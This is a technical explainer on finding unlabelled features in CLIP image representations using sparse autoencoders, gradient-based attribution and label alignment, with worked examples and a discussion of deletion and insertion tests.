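# Finding unlabelled features in vision-language models by attribution and label alignment

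## How CLIP scores images and how its representation is split into components

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and developers now use CLIP and its successors to process images in larger systems for retrieval, captioning and visual reasoning. CLIP learned from images and their accompanying text rather than from a fixed list of things to recognise, so it could learn any visual pattern that helped match the two, including patterns nobody would have thought to name. To find such patterns, researchers split the network's internal representation into parts and ask what each part responds to and how much it changes the score.

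### From an image and a prompt to a score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with the same number of entries for images and texts. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of N matched pairs, and adjusts both encoders so that matched pairs score higher and mismatched pairs score lower. The score is based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and does not depend on their magnitudes. To classify an image, a user writes one prompt per class ("a photo of a butterfly"), embeds the image and the prompts, and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image.

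The image encoders that matter here are Vision Transformers. Such an encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds one further token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In a stack of transformer blocks the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and by the last block the class token carries a summary of the whole image. Only the class token goes on from there. Call its vector at this point $h$. First comes LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and bias. A learned matrix $W$ then projects the result into the space that images and texts share:

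$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\,W, \qquad y(h,t) = \frac{z \cdot t}{\|z\|\,\|t\|}$$

Here $z$ is the final image embedding, $t$ is the prompt embedding, and $y$ is the score. The text encoder computes $t$ in much the same way, from its last layer's output at the end-of-text token.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) study which internal parts of CLIP drive its scores. They analyse the network at $h$, the vector that CLIP uses directly for its prediction, and concede that this may miss what happens in earlier layers.

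The prompt enters the formula only at the end, so $h$ is the same for every prompt. How strongly a pattern is present in $h$ is therefore different from how much it affects a particular score. The effect is also not additive, because LayerNorm and cosine similarity both divide by the size of a whole vector. The same amount of a pattern in $h$ can shift the score by different amounts in different images, depending on what else $h$ contains.

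### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious parts to examine are neurons, the individual entries of a layer's vector. Some are hard to interpret, and the standard example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a different design from CLIP. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in it that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether the neuron was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, the researchers computed an image that excites it as strongly as possible. The image showed recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, suggesting that the neuron responds to each of these rather than to a shared property.

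Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the term more strictly. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the network's behaviour on both. Polysemantic neurons complicate any account of how a network works because their meanings multiply across connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 connections between meanings.

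The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction. Features that are not quite perpendicular interfere with one another, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains that this can be tolerable when each feature is rare, because two features then seldom occur together. Each neuron contributes to many of these directions, so a person who inspects one neuron alone sees a mixture of features.

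Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their account predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, which detect rare things such as floppy ears rather than common ones such as edges. They were much less sure that the exact geometry of the toy networks carries over to real ones. None of this evidence comes from CLIP. The closest support is a remark in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which relies on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, that features learned by contrastive training, the kind CLIP received, are often highly polysemantic.

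### Rewriting the class token as a sum of directions

If features are directions and not neurons, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose once the large network is finished, leaving the large one untouched. It takes the vector $h$, computes from it a very long list of numbers, sets nearly all of them to zero, and tries to rebuild $h$ from the few that remain. Dreyer and colleagues write the result as

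$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(h)\,v_j + b + \varepsilon(h)$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction of length one that the SAE has learned, and it is the same for every image. Its activation $a_j(h)$ is how strongly that direction is present in this image. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and the error $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The equation is exact for any SAE because it includes this error, but a worse SAE leaves more of $h$ in $\varepsilon(h)$, where no direction accounts for it. For example, the representation of an image of a dog on a beach might be a sum of directions for dogs, sand and, more weakly, wet fur, plus a remainder. From here on, a component is one unit of the representation, either a neuron or one of these learned directions.

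There are two common ways to enforce sparsity in an SAE. One is to penalise the sum of its activations, which pushes small ones to zero. The other, used in top-k SAEs, is to keep only the k largest activations for each image. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Makhzani and Frey used top-k autoencoders on images as early as 2013, and language-model researchers later took up sparse autoencoders before the technique returned to vision. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, were among the first to apply SAEs to CLIP. They used the sum penalty and trained on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, though the SAE itself needs no captions or labels.

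Dreyer and colleagues used the top-k rule with k = 64 and 30,000 components, many times the number of entries in $h$. They trained one SAE for each of several CLIP models, from the small ViT-B/32 to the large ViT-H/14, where the letter gives the size of the network and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. They trained each SAE on the training images of ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, for 30 rounds, each using a random tenth of the images. The loss compares each original vector with its reconstruction after scaling both to length one, so it depends only on their directions. It includes the patch tokens as well as the class token, although the later analysis uses only the class token.

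These settings affect which features can be found later. An SAE trained only on ImageNet is unlikely to learn a direction for something that CLIP learned from web data but that rarely appears in ImageNet. Researchers also choose the number of active components. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), for example, trains SAEs on CLIP's class token with 10, 32 and 64. Not every component in a dictionary is usable. Of the 30,000 components for the ViT-L/14 model, 17,455 were active on at least 20 images, the minimum that Dreyer and colleagues required for their interpretability statistics.

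Rao and colleagues tested whether the SAE's components are easier to interpret than CLIP's own neurons. They showed people the images that most strongly activate a given component or neuron and asked whether those images had something recognisable in common. The SAE's components did clearly better. Dreyer and colleagues gave every component the closest name from a long list. The SAE's components were given 5,363 different names, against fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a classical method of finding directions in data. Some of that gap arises because principal component analysis can't return more directions than the vector has entries, so the user study is the better evidence. Rao and colleagues caution that sparsity does not guarantee a human-readable component, and Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or have no causal role.

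Besides using an SAE, one can also split the representation by where its parts come from. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) write it as a sum of contributions from image patches, layers and attention heads (the units within a layer that carry out attention). They find that some heads have specific roles, such as capturing shape or location.

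### What a component responds to

A learned component has no label. To find out what it represents, researchers run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the component most strongly, called its top-activating images. If these show sleeping cats, dogs and babies, the component presumably has to do with sleep. Rao and colleagues found such a component, and its top images showed sleepers of different species in four datasets, none of which they had used to train the SAE. This consistency makes it less likely that the interpretation reflects a peculiarity of one dataset. A few dozen images are enough for most purposes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its ImageNet experiments the average embedding of a component's top images had settled by 30 images.

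Interpreting a component from its top-activating images has a known weakness, because things that occur together in photographs also occur together in those images. A component for a bird's stripes and a component for the colour of those stripes can have almost the same top images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how well an observer can predict a component's activity from such images. They showed GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, a component's top images and two new images, and asked which of the two activated the component more. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 61 to 67 per cent of the time on three datasets of bird species and car models, and 72 to 75 per cent on ImageNet. Adding images that barely activated the component raised the first range to 68 to 73 per cent. The test was deliberately hard, because the two images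 in each pair had similar embeddings. It used the encoders DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 with SAEs on patch tokens, so the figures don't apply directly to CLIP's class token. They do suggest that top images narrow down a component's meaning much less than their similarity would lead one to expect.

The location of a component's strongest activation can also mislead. Attention mixes information from across the image, so the patch where a component is most active may not be the patch that activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in CLIP back to the patches that caused them and often found that these were in a different part of the image. One component that seemed to detect open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose, so they renamed it "roaring face".

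### The limits of asking about known concepts

Older techniques for inspecting a network begin with a concept that the researcher supplies. Kim and colleagues introduced one such technique, the concept activation vector, in 2018. The researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't, then finds the direction inside the network that separates the two sets. How the zebra score changes with small steps along that direction indicates whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. Another technique, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. For CLIP, some methods, including one by Bhalla and colleagues (2024), break an image embedding down into a fixed list of named concepts.

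All of these methods can test only for concepts that somebody thought to ask about. Suppose that a skin lesion classifier relies on a reddish tint in the background of the photograph. A dermatologist who probes it for the lesion's border, asymmetry and colour may find all three and miss the tint. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues criticise both concept activation vectors and probes for leaving unexamined the part of the model that the chosen concepts do not cover, which is where an unsuspected fault would be. Rao and colleagues observe that a list may also include concepts that the network cannot detect.

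Barez and colleagues still recommend a fixed list when someone knows what to look for, but they favour discovery when the concern is a failure nobody has foreseen. They also note that a network may use concepts people have no word for, which no list can contain.

Inspecting 17,455 sets of images for every prompt of interest is impractical. *From What to How* therefore gives each component two scores and sends a human inspector only the components with a high value on one and a low value on the other. Relevance is the component's estimated contribution to the score of a given image and prompt. Label alignment is the degree to which the component's top-activating images match a given label, as judged by a separate vision-language model. A component that matches no label in the vocabulary, the fixed list of labels, counts as unlabelled. Earlier work developed the two ideas separately. Network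 Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the activations of neurons with a large set of images in which people had marked the concepts by hand. Concept Relevance Propagation (Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) calculated how much individual components contributed to a single prediction. SemanticLens combined the two early in 2025 and used a model such as CLIP for the labelling, but it worked on neurons, and its method for computing relevance was not yet available for Vision Transformers. A few months later, several of the same researchers applied the approach to CLIP itself in *From What to How*, using SAE components instead of neurons and computing relevance from gradients.

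## Measuring a component's influence on a prediction

Relevance, unlike activation, depends on the prompt. The same component can matter a great deal to "a photo of a dog" and hardly at all to "a photo of a beach". Dreyer and colleagues define it as the amount by which the score falls when one sets the component's activation to zero and leaves the rest of the representation as it was:

$$R_j(h,t) = y(h,t) - y(h - a_j v_j,\; t)$$

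"The rest" means the other activations, the bias $b$ and the SAE's error $\varepsilon$. A component with positive relevance raises the score for this prompt, and one with negative relevance lowers it. An inactive component has zero relevance for every prompt, so at most 64 components of the top-k SAE need checking for any one image.

Researchers who study language models call this kind of test activation patching. They replace one component's activation with another value, usually the one it takes on a contrasting input, and run the rest of the network again. This measures the effect of the replacement exactly, but each component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

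### A gradient in place of removal

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. Picture the score plotted against one activation $a_j$, with everything else in $h$ fixed. Removal measures the difference in height between the current activation and zero. The shortcut draws the tangent to the curve at the current activation and follows that straight line back to zero. The change in height is then the slope times the distance:

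$$R_j(h,t) \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y(h,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which Dreyer and colleagues call activation times gradient, or Act×Grad. It takes little compute because $a_j$ enters $h$ only through the term $a_j v_j$, so the slope for component $j$ is the dot product of $v_j$ with the gradient of the score with respect to $h$. One backward pass yields that gradient, and each active component then needs only one dot product. Nanda's general version also needs a forward pass on a second input to supply the replacement values. He estimated that, for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, it would be 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position.

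Using the gradient saves much less computation at the last layer of CLIP, where only a LayerNorm, a projection and a cosine come after $h$. Removing each of the 64 active components exactly, one at a time, means repeating those three steps 64 times, without rerunning the image encoder. The gradient would save more at an earlier layer, where each removal would require rerunning the later blocks, or when scanning a large dataset against many prompts.

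### What the estimate consists of

The gradient can be worked out by hand, which shows what makes a component relevant. Suppose that LayerNorm's learned bias is zero. Every step from $h$ to $z$ is then linear except the division by the spread. Call the combination of the linear steps $A$. The image embedding $z$ is $Ah$ divided by a positive number, and such a division doesn't change a cosine, so

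$$y = \frac{Ah \cdot t}{\|Ah\|\,\|t\|}, \qquad Ah = \sum_j a_j\,Av_j + Ab + A\varepsilon$$

Each component adds its own vector to a sum, and the score is the cosine between that sum and the text embedding. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \frac{1}{\|Ah\|}\left(\frac{Av_j\cdot t}{\|t\|} - y\,\frac{Av_j\cdot Ah}{\|Ah\|}\right)$$

In the first term, more of the component moves the sum along the text direction. In the second, more of the component also makes the sum longer, and the cosine divides by that length. Dreyer and colleagues reach the same result by a longer route that keeps the two normalisations apart. Let $u_j = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_j)\,W$ be the image embedding that CLIP would produce if component $j$ were the only thing in $h$, and let $\mu$ stand for the average of a vector's entries. Then

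$$a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_j\;\frac{\|u_j\|}{\|z\|}\;\frac{\|v_j-\mu_{v_j}\|}{\|h-\mu_h\|}\left(\mathrm{LogitLens}_j(t) - y\,\frac{u_j\cdot z}{\|u_j\|\,\|z\|}\right)$$

The first term is the activation $a_j$. The two fractions compare the component's length with that of the whole representation, the first after the projection and the second before it. They matter even though every $v_j$ has length one, because subtracting the average and projecting can shrink one direction much more than another. They also make the same activation count for less in an image whose representation is long.

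The Logit Lens score is the cosine between $u_j$ and the text embedding. The technique comes from language models, where researchers apply the model's output step to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. The score uses no image, so it describes how a component relates to a prompt in general. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed on some language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because a model can represent the same feature differently at different layers. This would be a concern at earlier layers of CLIP, but not at $h$, because CLIP's own output step takes $h$ as its input.

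The remaining term, the correction, is the current score times the component's overlap with the image embedding. It is largest when the image already matches the prompt well and the component points in much the same direction as the image embedding. If $u_j$ points exactly along $z$, its Logit Lens score equals $y$ and its overlap is 1. The bracket is then zero, however active the component is, because more of the component would lengthen the image embedding without turning it. The bracket measures whether more of the component would turn the image embedding towards the prompt.

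All of this assumes that LayerNorm's bias is negligible. If it isn't, $z$ contains a constant vector that no component supplies, and the division by the spread no longer cancels out. The same constant would also be part of every $u_j$ and make different components' Logit Lens scores more similar. Automatic differentiation includes the bias, however, so a large bias would undermine the closed form as an explanation without making Act×Grad less accurate.

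### A constructed example with two components

This invented example has two components and omits LayerNorm, the projection, the bias and the SAE error. The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors, their activations are 3 and 4, and the text embedding points along $v_1$. The first component might represent a dog and the second the beach behind it, while the prompt is only about the dog.

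The image vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. For $v_1$, the relative size is 3/5, the Logit Lens score is 1, and the correction is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the estimated relevance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.384. For $v_2$, the relative size is 4/5, the Logit Lens score is 0, and the correction is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the estimated relevance is 0.8 × (0 − 0.48) = −0.384.

Exact removal gives different numbers. Without $v_1$, the image vector is (0, 4), which is at right angles to the text vector, so the score drops from 0.6 to 0 and the relevance is 0.6. Without $v_2$, the image vector is (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the text vector, so the score rises from 0.6 to 1 and the relevance is −0.4.

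| Measure | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | What it leaves out | Work for one image and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Lens | 1 | 0 | the image altogether | one cosine per component, reusable for every image |
| Activation × Logit Lens | 3 | 0 | relative size and the correction | the same, times the activation |
| Act×Grad | 0.384 | −0.384 | the curve between the current activation and zero | one backward pass for all components |
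| Integrated Gradients, one activation at a time | 0.6 | −0.4 | a small remainder that shrinks with more steps | several gradients per component |
| Exact removal | 0.6 | −0.4 | what happens when several components go at once | one new score per component |

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the current activation with the average slope at several points between that activation and zero. If only one activation changes, the average slope times the distance approaches the exact effect of removal as the number of points grows, which is why the two agree in the table. The method can also shrink all activations together, so that each set of gradients serves every component. Dreyer and colleagues use 10 points and say that N points take about N times as much computation as Act×Grad, which fits this joint version. In the joint version, the values divide among the components the difference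 between the image's score and the score with every component switched off. The two-component example can't illustrate this because it has no bias or error term, so the path ends at the zero vector, which has no direction and therefore no cosine.

Logit Lens and its product with the activation both assign the beach a value of 0 because the beach has nothing in common with the text. But the beach component is four fifths as long as the image vector, which lowers the score to 0.6. Only the measures that take the rest of the image into account reflect this effect. The gradient-based measures also performed best overall when Dreyer and colleagues removed and restored components in real CLIP models.

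### Why the relevances sum to zero

The two estimates in the example cancel, and this is no accident of the numbers. Suppose that one multiplies the whole vector $h$ by 1.01. LayerNorm divides by the spread, which has grown by the same factor, so its output and the score stay as they were. But multiplying $h$ by 1.01 also means raising every activation, the bias and the error by one per cent. To first order, the effect of that on the score is one per cent of the sum of all the relevances. Since the score hasn't moved, the sum must be zero:

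$$\sum_j a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} + R_b + R_\varepsilon = 0$$

Here $R_b$ and $R_\varepsilon$ are the relevances of the SAE's bias and error, calculated in the same way. The argument holds even if the LayerNorm bias is large, because LayerNorm adds it after the division. It also applies to any output computed from LayerNorm's result, including that of a linear classifier trained on image embeddings. In a real SAE, the components' relevances need not sum to zero, because their sum offsets $R_b + R_\varepsilon$. Exact removal doesn't constrain the sum in this way. In the example, its two values add up to 0.2, which is neither zero nor the score.

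In a skin lesion classifier built on a medical version of CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues found two components for red or pink background hues and gave their mean relevance as 4.9 and 2.8 per cent of the model's output. If all the relevances, including the remainder, sum to zero, these percentages are not shares of a whole, and the hues cannot be said to account for nearly eight per cent of the output. The percentage also depends on what the relevance is divided by. In the two-component example, 0.384 is 64 per cent of the score, half of the summed absolute relevance, and all of the positive relevance. Relevances are therefore safer as a ranking, or as a comparison between components under one stated denominator.

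The score can be divided into parts that do add up to it. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a common trick in work on language models, which is to treat LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant so that the operation becomes linear. Doing this for CLIP, and also treating the length of $z$ as a constant, removes the correction. Each component's part is then its activation times its relative size times its Logit Lens score. In the example, the parts are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the score. These parts describe how the score is made up, whereas Act×Grad estimates how the score would change if a component were weaker. Kramár and colleagues compared the two treatments in a toy network that only normalises a vector. Holding the divisor constant mostly increased the error for small changes to the vector, and generally reduced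 it for changes that turned the vector by more than 60 degrees.

The zero sum also helps explain negative relevance. The beach gets −0.384 because it dilutes the dog's part of the representation, not because a beach is evidence against a dog. Such dilution often has no effect on classification. Removing a component at right angles to two prompts changes both scores by the same factor, so it can't alter which of two positive scores is higher. To explain why CLIP chose one class over another, one can subtract the relevance for the second prompt from that for the first. Nanda recommends a similar metric for language models, the difference between the scores of two answers, because anything that favours both equally cancels out.

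### Zero as the reference value

An activation can also be set to a reference value $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ other than zero. The estimate then becomes $(a_j - a_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\partial y/\partial a_j$, and what it measures depends on the reference. With a reference of zero, it measures the contribution of the component's presence. With the component's average activation over many images, it measures the contribution of the activation's difference from that average. A component that is about equally active in nearly every photograph could therefore have a large relevance against zero and almost none against its average. With the component's activation on a second image, say the same dog on grass, the estimate measures the contribution of the difference in activation between the two images.

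Zero is a natural baseline for a top-k SAE component because nearly all components are zero on any given image, and zero means that the component's pattern is absent. A neuron has no comparable default value, and zero may be as unusual for it as any other number.

Removing a component may leave a vector unlike any that an image would produce. For example, removing a "dog" direction but keeping the directions for fur, ears and a leash doesn't produce the representation of a photograph without a dog. Nanda warns that an intervention may break a model's performance simply because it pushes the model outside its normal range of inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid values that never occur in practice by taking every replacement from a real prompt. This is harder with natural images, because a matching picture that lacks only one unnamed feature rarely exists, and the feature's meaning isn't known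 in advance. Setting the component to zero requires no matching picture, and in a search for unlabelled components this advantage probably outweighs the artificiality of the resulting vector.

### How far the straight line can be trusted

The evidence from language models looks discouraging at first. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between the gradient estimate and exact patching (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. Nanda found that the two methods agreed well in GPT-2 Small for the outputs of attention heads but poorly for the full vector passed between layers. He attributed this largely to LayerNorm, under which a change is small or large relative to the rest of the vector. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways important components can receive estimates near zero. In one, the current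 activation lies on a flat part of a curve that is steep elsewhere. In the other, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a slight error in either outweighs the difference.

Most of these problems arise in parts of the network that, in CLIP, come before $h$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the dominant error to the response of the whole downstream network, whose curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component and almost uncorrelated with it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, so other nonlinearities probably caused the error. CLIP has no attention layers or further neurons after $h$, so the only remaining curvature comes from normalisation. There is also no later component that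 could compensate for a missing one, as some attention heads in GPT-2 do.

That curvature is easy to assess. Let $s_j = a_j\|Av_j\|/\|Ah\|$ be the component's size relative to the whole image vector, and $c_j$ its overlap with the image embedding. With the LayerNorm bias at zero again, the estimate and the exact effect are

$$\text{estimate} = s_j\,(\mathrm{LogitLens}_j - y\,c_j), \qquad \text{exact} = y - \frac{y - s_j\,\mathrm{LogitLens}_j}{\sqrt{1 - 2s_jc_j + s_j^2}}$$

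The estimate and the exact effect agree closely when $s_j$ is small. For example, an invented component might have a tenth of the image vector's length, an overlap of 0.1 and a Logit Lens score of 0.3, in an image that scores 0.25. The estimate is then 0.0275 and the exact effect 0.0289, a gap of about five per cent. The components in the worked example have 60 and 80 per cent of the vector's length, and the estimate for $v_1$ is too small by more than a third. The estimate for $v_2$ is close, at −0.384 against −0.4, only because errors of different orders cancel. The linear estimate is therefore least reliable for components that dominate an image, which are among those an inspector would want to examine first.

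Researchers have proposed ways to correct the estimate when exact removal takes too much computation. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor series, which captures how the slope changes and takes about as much computation as three backward passes. In the constructed example, this improves the estimate for $v_1$ from 0.384 to 0.591 but worsens the estimate for $v_2$ from −0.384 to −0.561. They warn that a single correction can overshoot when the change is large, and they recommend splitting the change into smaller steps. Using two steps brings the estimate for $v_2$ to −0.482. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, using five steps cut the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent.

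*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures the exact effects of a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining estimates. This works because the errors have a pattern. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and on a single prompt the errors of many components had the same sign. Such a correction is hardly necessary at CLIP's last layer, where a researcher can rank components by Act×Grad across a whole dataset and then compute the exact effect of every component that looks important.

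Neither the estimate nor exact removal of single components accounts for joint effects. If two SAE components represent nearly the same pattern, each can seem to have only a modest influence because the other remains, even though removing both would change the score a lot. Zhang and Wang note that such interactions add a term for every pair of components. With 64 active components, there are 2,016 pairs for each image and prompt.

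## Activation as a substitute for attribution

Because a component's activation doesn't depend on the prompt, researchers can compute it once per image and reuse it with any text. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use activation instead of relevance in one of their searches for unexpected components. How much information this loses depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### What activation has in its favour

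The main difficulty with using attribution to search for unexpected features is that there is no fixed list of prompts to test. People can write anything, and a component that has no effect on the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 class names may still affect the score for "a scanned invoice". Dreyer and colleagues value activation because it comes from inside the model and does not depend on the prompt. They also expect highly active components to influence predictions for many different prompts. The computing time for attribution is a minor consideration at CLIP's last layer, even for the 50 million pairs formed by ImageNet's 50,000 test images and 1,000 class names.

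The formula for relevance supports them up to a point, because activation is one of its factors. One can even work out the largest relevance that a component could have in a given image if the prompt were free to vary. Take LayerNorm's bias to be zero, and let $s_j$ be the component's size relative to the image vector and $c_j$ its overlap with the image embedding, as before. The bracket in the formula is then the dot product of the text direction with the part of the component's direction that lies at right angles to the image embedding. That part has length $\sqrt{1-c_j^2}$, and a dot product with a unit vector can't exceed it, so

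$$\max_t\left|a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\right| = s_j\sqrt{1-c_j^2}$$

A component with two per cent of the image vector's length can therefore have an estimated relevance of at most 0.02, whatever the text. In the dog-and-beach example, the limit is 0.48 for both components, and their estimated relevances to the dog prompt were 0.384 and −0.384. The limit applies only to the gradient estimate, so exact removal can give a higher value when a component dominates an image, as it did for the dog (0.6).

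Low activation is good evidence that a component doesn't matter in an image, but high activation shows only that it could matter for some prompt. Even then, there may be no sentence whose embedding is near the direction that would maximize the component's attribution.

The ceiling also gives a better ranking than raw activation, which Dreyer and colleagues use, because it accounts for a component's relative size and its overlap with the image embedding. Both come from the forward pass, so ranking by $s_j\sqrt{1-c_j^2}$ still needs no prompt or gradient.

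The SAE's top-k rule discards some features before any ranking begins. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that SAEs trained on activations alone tend to neglect features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output. The paper's SAE also uses gradients to decide which k components to keep. With an ordinary top-k SAE, whatever the rule drops ends up in the error term, where neither activation nor Act×Grad can credit it to a component.

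### What activation leaves out

An activation does not show whether a component raises or lowers the score. A ranking by activation also stays the same for every prompt, so in the dog-and-beach example it puts the beach first even when the prompt is about the dog.

Even so, rankings by activation and by relevance could largely agree in practice. They will if activations vary much more between components than the bracketed terms in the relevance formula do, which only a test on a real model can show.

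### Removing and restoring components in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues ran such a test on CLIP ViT-L/14. They took the first 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 test images each, and used the class name as the prompt. For local deletion, they ranked the components by some score separately for each image, set the activations of the top ten to zero one after another, and recorded the match between image and text after each step. A good ranking makes the match fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For global deletion, they averaged each component's score over the 50 images of a class and removed the same components from all 50. Insertion starts with every activation at zero and restores the components in order, so a larger area is better.

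They compared six ways of ordering the components:

- Act×Grad
- Integrated Gradients with 10 points
- activation times Logit Lens
- Logit Lens alone
- Energy, which multiplies a component's activation by the length of its direction
- a random order of the active components

Every direction in these SAEs has length one, so Energy is simply activation.

The areas are in hundredths, on the same scale as the image–text score, and can be read as the average score over the steps. In the two deletion tests, where lower is better, the random order gave 25.3 and 25.7. Energy, the activation score, gave 19.2 and 21.5, and Logit Lens gave 20.0 in both. Act×Grad, Integrated Gradients and activation times Logit Lens all gave around 17. Activation therefore achieved between half and four fifths of the best scores' improvement over a random order. That improvement comes from ordering the active components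 well, since the random order also uses only active components. On insertion, where higher is better, Energy reached 19.6 against 10.0 for the random order, and the gradient-based scores were higher still. The standard errors are about 0.01, so chance variation between images can't explain these gaps, although each model had only one SAE.

These results may not hold for other prompts or other ways of removing components. The prompt was always the correct class name, and most ImageNet photographs centre on the object it names, so much of the representation is about the prompt. This favours ranking by activation. If the prompt described something in the background, the activation ranking would stay the same and would probably pick the wrong components. The test also favours Act×Grad, because it sets activations to zero and Act×Grad estimates the effect of doing so. A test that replaced activations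 with their averages might order the scores differently.

Activation times Logit Lens does nearly as well as Act×Grad on deletion, although it does not account for the rest of the image. This is probably because CLIP's scores are low, around 0.25 here. The correction for a component with an overlap of 0.1 is therefore only 0.025, which is small compared with the Logit Lens score of any component that matches the prompt well. The correction matters more for components that match the prompt poorly, but those never reach the top ten.

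On insertion, activation times Logit Lens often falls behind other methods. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that in the early steps, a component's alignment with the text and its interaction with other components matter more than its strength. For example, if $h$ contained only one component, the score would equal that component's Logit Lens score, whatever the size of its activation. Act×Grad partly accounts for how components interact. Integrated Gradients generally does best when many components are removed, presumably because a gradient measured on the intact image becomes unreliable once much of the image vector is gone.

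Energy also gave an odd result at the first step of deletion or insertion in ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14. Dreyer and colleagues infer that some highly active components contribute nothing to the output and may even work against it. In the formula, such a component has a Logit Lens score no higher than the correction. A component that is strongly active in almost every photograph would fit this description, because it would lengthen each image vector without turning it towards any class. If that is the cause, checking how often each component is active would identify most of these components without a gradient.

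### The choice of reference images

Global deletion needs a set of images to average over, and the choice of set matters a great deal. In a further test, Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 randomly chosen images instead of the 50 images of the class. Every score that depends on images did much worse, and Logit Lens, which uses no images, did best by a clear margin.

The problem probably comes from the averaging, not the gradients. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 500 images contains on average half an image of any one class. Suppose a component for a rare fish has a relevance of 0.05 in the one sampled image that shows the fish and is inactive in the other 499. Its average is 0.0001. A component for blue water with a relevance of 0.002 in 100 of the images averages 0.0004 and ranks higher, although removing it from a photograph of the fish affects the output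 far less. Average activation has the same problem, because it favours whatever is common in the sample.

The result is stronger evidence against averaging over mixed images than for Logit Lens. Averaging only over images in which the component is active would remove most of the dilution. The activation search in CLIP nearly does this by averaging over the 20 images that activate each component most. A relevance score averaged over a whole dataset is still diluted, so it can miss a feature that is rare but decisive wherever it appears.

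### Representing a class and driving its score

The difference between activation and influence is easier to see in classifiers with a fixed list of outputs. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied two such classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B. They used Integrated Gradients to compute how much each channel (one feature detector, summed over all positions in the image) contributed to the top class. For ResNet-50, they did this on 50,000 ImageNet images and found that, at every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. Many channels were active but contributed little to the decision.

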